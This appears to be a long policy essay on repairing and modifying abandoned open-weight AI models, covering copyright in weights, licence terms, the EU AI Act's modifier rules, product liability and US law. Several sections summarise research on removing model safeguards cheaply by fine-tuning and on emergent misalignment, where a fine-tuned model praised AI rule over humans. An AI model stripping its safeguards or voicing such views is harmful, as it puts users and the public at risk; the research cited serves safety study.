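Incompatible software is probably the easiest fault to fix. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* points out that the weights are separate from the program that runs them, and that a different program can run the same weights if it follows the same design. Volunteers and companies already maintain programs that each run many models, so the charity doesn't depend on Meta to make Llama work on newer computers. Fisker drivers similarly benefited from suppliers that stayed in business after the carmaker failed.

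The charity can't correct the original training. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most developers of open models publish the weights but not the training code and data. If Llama keeps making the same mistake, users can't remove the text that caused it and retrain the model. Few could afford to anyway, since Meta used about 1.46 million hours of processor time to train even the smallest Llama 3.1 model, and renting that much would cost millions of dollars.

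There is also no way to repair every copy. If a researcher discovers a phrase that reliably bypasses Llama's refusals, she can publish a corrected version, but each user has to hear about it and install it, and anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it.

### Does anyone own the weights?

Whether the charity needs permission for its repairs depends partly on whether copyright protects weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that in the United States it probably doesn't. Copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. The Copyright Office refuses to register a picture if a person only typed a prompt and the machine determined the result, and the same reasoning could apply to weights. Copyright also excludes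 procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn an input into an output. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, also considers copyright in weights unlikely.

No court has settled whether copyright protects model weights. A developer could argue that it does, since courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer persuasively that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, while weights have no such original.

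If they are right, the charity needs no copyright licence to change Llama's weights or give the changed weights to another charity. Meta would still own any ordinary program code it supplied with the weights.

A Wolters Kluwer article finds much the same obstacles to copyright in the European Union, but suggests that developers there may still have a database right. EU law protects a database for 15 years if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. However, the EU's Court of Justice doesn't count money spent on creating the contents, and training seems to create the weights. The article argues that training organises information already present in the data. This argument is weak, because nobody could find the weights in the training data and collect them.

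The database right would matter to repairers because it could cover a fine-tuned model that still contained a substantial part of the original. But only makers based in the EU qualify, so the right would be more useful to a French developer such as Mistral than to Meta, unless Meta could show that its Irish subsidiary had made the investment.

Even if Meta owns no rights in the weights, other people might. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights can be a copy or derivative of the works in the training data, and that a fine-tuned model can be a further derivative. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs used in training. A week later, however, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the song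 lyrics they could reproduce.

On the Munich court's view, a charity that copies a model might infringe the rights of a songwriter who has never dealt with Meta, and Meta's permission would be no defence. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) also requires users to compensate Meta for any third-party claim arising from their use or distribution of Llama.

### Owner of a copy, or licensee?

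If courts did find copyright in weights, an American user might rely on section 117 of the Copyright Act, which lets the owner of a copy of a computer program adapt it when that is an essential step in using the program on a machine. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), a programmer wrote custom software for a company, then left and told the company not to modify it. The Second Circuit allowed the company to fix bugs, move the programs to a new system and add features, which is very close to what users of an abandoned model want to do.

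However, section 117 protects people who own their copy, and software companies usually insist that they license copies rather than sell them. The leading case is *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), which concerned a man selling used copies of a design program on eBay. The Ninth Circuit held that a customer is a licensee, not an owner, if the developer specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. Llama's licence, which sends disputes to California's courts, clearly meets the first and third conditions. Its restriction on transfer is weaker, since Meta lets users pass on copies if they include the licence and a few notices. A court could go either way, but the word "non-transferable" in the licence would help Meta.

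Section 117 has two other limits. First, it covers only computer programs, which the Act defines as sets of statements or instructions. It would apply if a court protected weights as a kind of program, but not if the court protected them as a compilation of data. Second, an owner may not transfer an adapted copy without the copyright owner's permission. Most people depend on someone else's repairs, but while the charity could fix its own Llama, it would need permission to give the repaired version to a similar charity.

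European law gives people more freedom to correct errors. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the Belgian government's recruitment office had decompiled a supplier's program (translated it back into code a programmer can read) to disable a faulty function. The Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may do this without the supplier's consent if it is necessary to correct an error that affects how the program works. A contract may regulate how the purchaser makes corrections, for example by making the supplier responsible for maintenance, but it may not forbid correction altogether. The purchaser may not use the decompiled code for other purposes.

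The ruling would help someone with an abandoned program, but it is hard to apply to model weights. It interprets a directive on computer programs, and a file of numbers may not count as one. A right to decompile also wouldn't help, because users can already read the weights but can't make sense of them. They would have to rely on the more general right behind the ruling, which is to alter a program to correct an error. The Court defines an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction. A model that invents a tenant's name might qualify, but a model that lacks information about a law passed after its training, or refuses to explain how to make a weapon, is working as its maker designed it.

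Many European users of Llama 4 may not be lawful purchasers. They pay nothing for it, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) does not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals or companies based in the EU. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. A German company may use an American company's product that includes Llama 4, but it has no licence to download the weights and modify them.

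### What the licences allow

For most other users, Meta's licence grants more than section 117 or *Top System* would. It lets them copy, modify and redistribute Llama 4, and as between them and Meta, they own their modifications. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) contains the same terms. The licence has no expiry date, but Meta may end it if the user breaks its terms, and it ends automatically if the user brings an intellectual property infringement suit over Llama. Neither version ends when Meta stops supporting a model.

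Someone who publishes a modified Llama model must display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". This gives Meta credit, but it may also mislead people who download a volunteer's repair of an abandoned model, because they will see Meta's brand on a repair that Meta had nothing to do with.

Meta's use policy forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" or to enable functions that Meta disabled. The charity may still teach Llama a new language, but if the model refuses to summarise a tenant's letter about domestic violence, training it to stop refusing might break the policy. Meta's FAQ invites people whose use is prohibited by the terms to write in for individual consideration, but a developer that had closed could not reply.

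Google's older licence, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, is stricter about termination. It allows people to modify earlier Gemma models if they pass on Google's restrictions to anyone who receives the result. The February 2024 version of the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids attempts to get around safety filters. If Google terminates the agreement for a breach, the user must delete every copy of Gemma and everything made from it. Google also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although it's hard to see how it could reach a copy on an offline computer.

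The original terms also included a sentence instructing users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma. Willison (2024) objected that avoiding unwanted updates is one of the main benefits of running your own model. Google's April 2026 revision of the terms does not contain that sentence.

Google gave up most of these controls in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 grants permission permanently and places no limits on how people use the software, though users lose their patent rights under it if they bring certain patent suits. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that 61.4% had a permissive licence of this kind. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy in their documentation or licence. NVIDIA's own licence also lets people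 create and distribute altered models. The owners of most popular open models have therefore not forbidden users to remove the safeguards.

Licence restrictions on open-weight models may be hard to enforce. If weights have no copyright, the licence can work only as a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets Llama from a stranger's website may never have clicked to accept Meta's terms. Chae and colleagues add that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Some courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley found that, by late 2024, no developer had sought money or a court order over such terms. Developers had done no more than suspend accounts, although people were openly using image generators to make sexual pictures of others without consent.

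California's AI Transparency Act relies on licences to preserve a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. The developers it covers must require licensees to keep this ability, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed it. Once a developer has closed, there may be nobody to discover the removal or revoke the licence.

### Losing safeguards by accident

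The housing charity does not want to remove any safeguard, but ordinary fine-tuning may weaken them anyway. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They gave two models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning the models on harmless instruction-following examples, and had another model judge the answers. A small Llama 2 model's rate of harmful answers rose from well under 1% to about 16%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, the rate rose from about 5% to more than 30%.

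Both models are now old, but later work has found the same weakness. Cisco's *State of AI Security* (2025) reported that Llama 2 variants trained for finance, medicine and law were more than three times as likely as the original model to follow instructions designed to defeat their safeguards, and 22 times as likely to produce a harmful response. These figures need some caution because Cisco sells protection against such failures, and a large multiple can start from a very small number.

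*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that training on harmless data can make a model less safe. It also found that safety measurements are unstable, since trivial changes in the training produced surprisingly different scores. The "reasonable basis" standard from emissions law would require a maintainer to test a model after repairing it, but one good result might be luck.

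A flaw in the training material can harm a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it then gave answers such as praise for AI ruling over humans about 20% of the time, while the unaltered model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A charity that trained Llama on carelessly chosen letters therefore couldn't assume that a mistake in them would affect only its summaries, though it would not necessarily get a hostile model.

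None of these experiments measured harm to anyone. A model that complies with 16% of a list of dangerous requests poses little danger in an office where nobody makes such requests. The danger is greater if the charity puts the model on its website as a chatbot for tenants, some of whom may be suicidal, or uploads it for others to use.

Documentation would help the next user judge the risk, but it is patchy. Chae and colleagues found that nearly all of the 500 models had a model card, a page describing the model, but only about three-quarters included any specific safety information. A model's popularity did not predict how well its developer had documented it. They also propose a standard safety card that would list the models a model was built from and describe how its developers trained and tested its safeguards. This would be particularly useful for abandoned models, because the person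 repairing one can no longer ask its developer.

### Removing safeguards on purpose

People can deliberately remove a model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. Qi, Zeng and colleagues overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, reported stripping the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in half an hour, using a single processor. OpenAI can respond to such an attack by checking what customers submit and closing their accounts. Meta can't do either with a downloaded copy of Llama, and according to its FAQ, it can't see what people type into one.

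Researchers have tried to train safeguards that resist removal, with disappointing results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined some of these defences and found that small changes to an attack could defeat protections that had looked durable in their developers' own tests. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, and it reports strong safeguards across the risks it measured. Those results describe the model as released, and they would be much more reassuring if Meta also showed how well the safeguards withstood attempts to train them away.

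A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data from which they had filtered text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject and no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

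This protection has limits. When the researchers supplied the missing information along with a question, the filtered models could use it, so connecting such a model to a search tool could undo much of the benefit. The models were small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering suits dangers that depend on specialised facts, but it can't do much about flattery, harassment or fraud, which a model can produce from ordinary language. It also makes the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

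It is also too late to filter Llama's training data, because material can be left out only when a model is trained from the beginning. Developers would therefore have to decide before release which dangerous capabilities they want a model to lack after they end support.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Developers have little control over a model once its weights leak, as Llama's history shows. Meta released the first version in February 2023 only to approved researchers. On 3 March someone leaked the weights on the message board 4chan, and people were soon running them on home computers. Hugging Face can delete a dangerous variant from its site, but not the copies that people have already made and can pass on.

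Weights can't be recalled once they spread, which is a strong reason for care before release. It is harder to establish how much danger an additional open model creates. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that this danger should be measured against what people could already do with search engines, hosted models and existing software. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that most of it didn't make this comparison well enough to show how much open models added to the risk. NTIA reached a similar view in its July 2024 report on open weights, which recommended that the US government monitor the risks but not restrict release at that stage.

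OpenAI attempted such a comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The altered model was still less capable than o3, OpenAI's hosted model, and only slightly better in biology than the open models already available. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it was not a neutral judge, but it was right to test an altered version because that is what an attacker would use.

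If each developer compares its new model only with the last one somebody else released, every step will look small, but open models can still become very dangerous over a few years. A fixed limit on what open models may be able to do, regardless of what competitors have published, would avoid this. Meta already applies its own thresholds before releasing weights. But one company or country can't make such a limit work alone, since Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on sites such as Hugging Face by late 2025, according to VentureBeat.

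The comparison is more favourable for an abandoned model. On a widely used index of general ability, Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 at release, while Muse Spark scored 52 a year later. As with GPT-4o, though, a model's age reduces concern about weapons more than concern about abuse that was never technically difficult. An old image generator can still make convincing sexual pictures of a real person for as long as copies circulate.

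The benefits of letting people keep and modify these models are easier to see. A charity that runs a model on its own computers can keep its letters in its office, and it can go on using a model it has tested even if a supplier closes or raises its price. Researchers can examine the weights, which they can't do with a hosted model, and can repeat one another's experiments on the same version. Much of what researchers know about how fine-tuning weakens safeguards comes from work on Llama. A ban on modification would take these benefits away from people who obey the law, while people who wanted to misuse a model could keep their copies and ignore the ban.

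Restricting particular acts makes more sense. Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful and forbid those, rather than leave this to developers' licences. Public authorities can already act in some cases. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The City Attorney did not need the model developers' help to sue, so the same approach would work if a developer had closed.

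Deliberately removing a model's protections against helping with mass-casualty weapons and publishing the result is a reasonable candidate for a new prohibition, because one upload can undo a careful developer's work for every later user. A law against that could still allow a charity to train its own copy on tenancy law. It is harder to decide how to treat a volunteer who uploads an improved version of Llama without knowing that she has weakened its refusals. Punishing her for an honest mistake would discourage the people who keep abandoned models working, but the law could reasonably require her to test the model before uploading it and publish the results.

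## The European Union's rules on who answers for a modified model

The European Union has rules on when someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties, but they would rarely require the volunteer who uploads a repaired Llama to test it first. The 2024 AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as Llama, can do many tasks, while a system is a finished application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission looks mainly at how much computing it took to modify a general-purpose model. For a system with a high-risk use, the test under the Act is what the change did. A separate directive covers who must compensate people injured by defective products.

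### The one-third test for general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name is its provider. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source releases are generally exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

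Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act does not specify when. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

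For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, about the scale of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, therefore took:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the same model on one billion tokens takes:

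6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

This is one five-thousandth of the threshold. Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, the test depends only on how much text the modifier used. She would need more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold, far more than a volunteer or a housing charity could train on.

Removing safeguards can take even less computation. One researcher stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in half an hour on a single processor. Even if that processor had performed 10¹⁵ operations every second, the total would be 1.8 × 10¹⁸, less than a millionth of the threshold.

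A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate how much computing the original developer used, especially if the developer has shut down. The Commission then substitutes a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other model. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use about one-eightieth of the lower figure.

Someone whose changes make them legally responsible for a modified model usually has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, they must notify the European Commission and take on all the safety duties for the modified model.

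### Why the Commission chose compute, and what the test misses

The Commission wanted a test that was easy for small developers to apply. They can estimate compute from the hardware they used or from the formula, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A modification above the threshold will probably also use a lot of new data, which justifies a new copyright policy and data summary. It may change the model's risks in ways its first developer could not foresee. The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated people differently according to the size of the model they changed.

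The European Commission concedes in the guidelines that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do and that few modifications may currently qualify. In its *General FAQ*, it presents the high threshold as a benefit because it lets most people adapt models without a heavy regulatory burden.

These are good reasons for using compute to decide who has to write documentation. They are much weaker reasons for using it to decide who has to check a model's safeguards, because training a model to stop refusing requests doesn't take much compute, even though adding a major new capability often does.

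The guidelines leave some room to deal with this. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, including in its systemic risk. Removing a very powerful model's refusals to help with weapons arguably changes its systemic risk a great deal, even if it takes little computing. But the FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. For now, the Commission will probably not take action against modifiers who stay below the threshold.

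Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. The original provider seems to stay responsible, even for a change it did not make, unless the modifier releases the model under her own name or trademark. That exception fits awkwardly with Meta's licence, which requires the name of a modified model to begin with "Llama". Orrick advises developers to protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring customers to report modifications and submit to audits, but a developer that has closed cannot receive those reports.

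The guidelines also do not specify whether successive modifications are counted together. Orrick recommends keeping a running total in case they are. This is sensible but not urgent for volunteers who update an abandoned model every year, since they would need 5,000 rounds of billion-token training to reach the threshold in the example. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Commission has not clearly defined the boundary between a model and a system either, which leaves it unclear whether some modified models escape regulation.

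*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers putting more duties on the original developer instead. A law could require developers to prevent fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards, or to refuse access to customers who had broken the rules before. These duties suit a hosted model but not weights people have already downloaded. The paper also considers making developers specify how far others can modify a model before they are likely to exceed its safety margin. This would work better for abandoned models, because a developer could publish the information with the weights and it would still be useful after the company closed.

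A duty to test modified models before publishing them could also apply regardless of how much compute the modification used. Applying it to every hobbyist's variant of a small model would be excessive, but limiting it to modified versions of models that posed systemic risk would cover the most dangerous cases and exempt most volunteers.

### High-risk systems: what the change does

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems for purposes such as hiring, education and policing. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a person or company becomes the provider of such a system by putting their own name on it, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, regardless of how much compute they use.

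A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan for it when assessing the system, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a program for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably modified the program substantially. If it only retrains the program on the past year's applications, or lowers the score an applicant needs, it is less clear whether the modification is substantial, although either change could affect who gets a job. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and he wants the Commission's forthcoming guidelines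 to include examples of changes that are substantial and changes that are not.

Schnurr's list of changes that could affect compliance includes replacing guardrails and reconfiguring filters. Under the test for high-risk systems, someone who switches off a filter could therefore become the system's provider without training anything, even though the compute test misses this kind of change.

Developers can also help whoever maintains a system later by describing expected updates and their limits in the original assessment. Updates within those limits are not substantial modifications. On a literal reading, the definition does not require the original provider to make the updates itself, so a maintainer might be able to follow a plan left by a company that has closed. A general-purpose chatbot has no such assessment, which makes it harder to determine whether someone has changed its purpose.

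Even a planned improvement to one system can cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates a patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If an engineer recalibrates the first system to make it more accurate, the second may become less reliable, although nobody changed it. An engineer who maintains an abandoned system would therefore have to test the others that depend on it.

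### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. When a modifier becomes the new provider of a high-risk system, the previous provider is no longer responsible for that system under the Act but must cooperate with the new one. The amended Article 25 specifies that this duty includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing where the new provider needs them to comply. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

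This duty is one of the closest things in AI law to a right to repair, because it makes a developer help someone who has modified its product. But a developer does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is large because any developer could add such a statement to its terms of use. The duty also does not require documentation to be deposited anywhere in case the developer closes.

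The amendments also postponed these rules, so nobody can yet be fined for ignoring Article 25. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most high-risk obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a significant change makes all the high-risk rules apply, including the conformity assessment. Under these rules, a company could therefore keep using an abandoned hiring program with a known bias, while an engineer who redesigned it to remove the bias might have to make the whole program comply. The exemption spares companies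 from reassessing every old product, but it also gives them a reason to leave old products unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect these providers to retrain an old model if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. A recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that users had already downloaded.

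### Product liability after a modification

The new Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for damage caused by defective products, whereas fines under the AI Act do not compensate anyone. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that day to write it into national law and have little room to depart from it, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used as an online service.

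Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable as a manufacturer. If product safety law defines a substantial modification for that kind of product, its definition applies. Otherwise, a change counts only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This test is close to the FDA's concept of remanufacturing. The Commission's compute guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law, so someone could use millions of times less compute than the one-third threshold and still be liable as a manufacturer.

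The directive protects a modifier from liability for defects in parts of the product that her modification did not affect. A mechanic who changes a car's brakes can easily show that she did not touch the airbag. Someone who fine-tunes a model may find it much harder to prove that the fine-tuning did not cause a bad answer, unless she kept the original model and can show that it gives the same answer.

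The directive also affects developers that end support. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a product was not defective when it was sold, but this defence fails if the defect results from a lack of safety updates that were within the manufacturer's control. According to the law firm Reed Smith, failing to provide security updates can itself make a product defective, and a company cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive does not oblige anyone to keep issuing updates, but a company that stops may be liable if someone is hurt as a result.

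A developer that has closed has no money to pay compensation and may no longer control updates. Goodwin mentions national compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but the directive makes these schemes optional for member states. An open-weight developer still in business could argue that it published a corrected version that the user never installed.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion protects a volunteer who publishes a repaired model for free, but not a company that builds that model into a product, so an injured customer would claim against the company. The exclusion may not protect a large company that gives weights away to promote its other business, because an activity can be commercial even if the product is free.

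The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover financial loss alone, so if a charity's model summarised a letter wrongly and a tenant lost money because she missed a court deadline, she would have to rely on ordinary national law.

### A clinic that updates an unsupported model

Suppose the clinic with the abandoned dictation model is private and in Belgium, and the developer released the model in 2025 before closing. In January 2027 the clinic's engineer fine-tunes the model to recognise the names of new drugs. She uses a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original, so she does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Turning dictation into letters is probably not a high-risk use. Then the model confuses two drugs with similar names, nobody notices, and a patient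 takes the wrong one and falls ill.

The patient could sue the clinic for negligence, as he could if a secretary had made the mistake. If the clinic counts as a manufacturer, he could also bring a product liability claim, which does not require proof of carelessness. It would not be enough for the clinic to show that it never sold the model, because the definition that DataGuidance quotes includes anyone who produces a product for their own use. The clinic's better argument is that the modification was not substantial, since the model still writes letters. The patient would reply that the training created a new hazard. The best evidence would be a comparison of the two versions on the same recordings. If the old model made the same mistake, the clinic could argue that its modification did not cause the defect.

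If the engineer had trained the model to suggest diagnoses, the clinic would probably be liable as a manufacturer, because that is a new purpose with obvious new risks. The EU's medical device rules could also apply, and from August 2028 the clinic could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

The clinic that kept the model working could face stricter liability than the developer that abandoned it, even if the developer were still in business. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that products placed on the market by 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new rules. Lawyers have long disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software at all.

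That seems unfair to the clinic, but less unfair than leaving the patient without a claim. The clinic chose to use the model, can test it and can buy insurance, while the patient probably never knew it existed. Clinics may respond by leaving outdated models unchanged. That would be unwise, since a clinic that knowingly uses a model that can't recognise new drugs may be negligent. Clinics would do better to keep the original weights, test each new version before using it and have a person check the drug names.

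### American law on modified models

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's rules on modifiers. California came closest with the bill SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused mass casualties or comparable harm. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model would have taken over these duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

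SB 1047 answered the question that the EU's guidelines leave open by making the original developer responsible for smaller modifications. Supporters of open models objected that a developer cannot control what strangers do with its weights. The bill's defenders could reply that it required only reasonable care, and that a developer can test before release how easily its safeguards can be removed. Because this duty would have applied before release, it would also have had much of its effect before a developer closed. Newsom objected instead that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

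California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but it does not make them responsible for versions modified by others. A volunteer or clinic that fine-tunes an existing model is far too small to have duties under the law.

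Another Californian law, AB 316, does apply to modifiers. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Someone who fine-tuned an abandoned model could not use that defense, though the plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the case.

American product liability is mostly state law made by judges. Traditionally, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, so a modification often helps the original maker avoid liability. Some courts still hold the maker liable for changes it should have foreseen, and fine-tuning is foreseeable when a developer publishes weights for people to adapt. Courts have not settled whether software is a product for this purpose, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability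 claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide.

### Laws aimed at what a modified model is for

Some newer rules depend on a model's purpose, not the amount of computing. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Nobody may put a system on the market that is intended to produce this material. The ban also covers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. Using a system is forbidden only if the user intends to create this material.

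The recitals list refusal training and output filters among the possible safeguards. They also clarify that a user who circumvents safeguards to create this material breaks the ban, while someone who uses a poorly protected system for a lawful purpose does not. This division is sensible for an abandoned image generator. A designer can keep using it for posters even if its maker never added the right filters, but a company that adapts it to undress people in photographs breaks the law, even if the adaptation takes very little training.

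The original developer's position is less certain. If someone has to retrain a model before it will produce the banned images, the developer can argue that the retraining is a significant technical modification. An opponent could reply that a change taking only a few minutes is not significant. Under the recitals, developers should correct misuse they learn about, but only through measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, and the recitals specifically mention open-source releases.

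The ban may not cover some hobbyists. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, and the Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. Someone who adapts a model at home and shares the weights with strangers could argue that they were not acting commercially and that they shared a model rather than a system. Criminal law may still apply, particularly if they make or possess images of child abuse.

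The British government dealt with this problem more directly in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Because the offence covers adapting and possessing a tool, prosecutors need not show that the person ran a business or had already produced an image. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can produce such images, since well-intentioned testers could otherwise break the law.

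An offence of this kind does not cover ordinary repair. A charity that fine-tunes Llama on tenancy law has not adapted it for abuse, even if the training accidentally weakens some refusals. But prosecutors may struggle when someone removes all of a model's refusals without giving a reason, because the model can serve many purposes and its maker may never have mentioned the criminal ones. The EU's test of foreseeable results and missing safeguards could cover such a model. A similar rule on help with biological weapons would probably need that test too, because someone who publishes such a model is unlikely to advertise it for making weapons.
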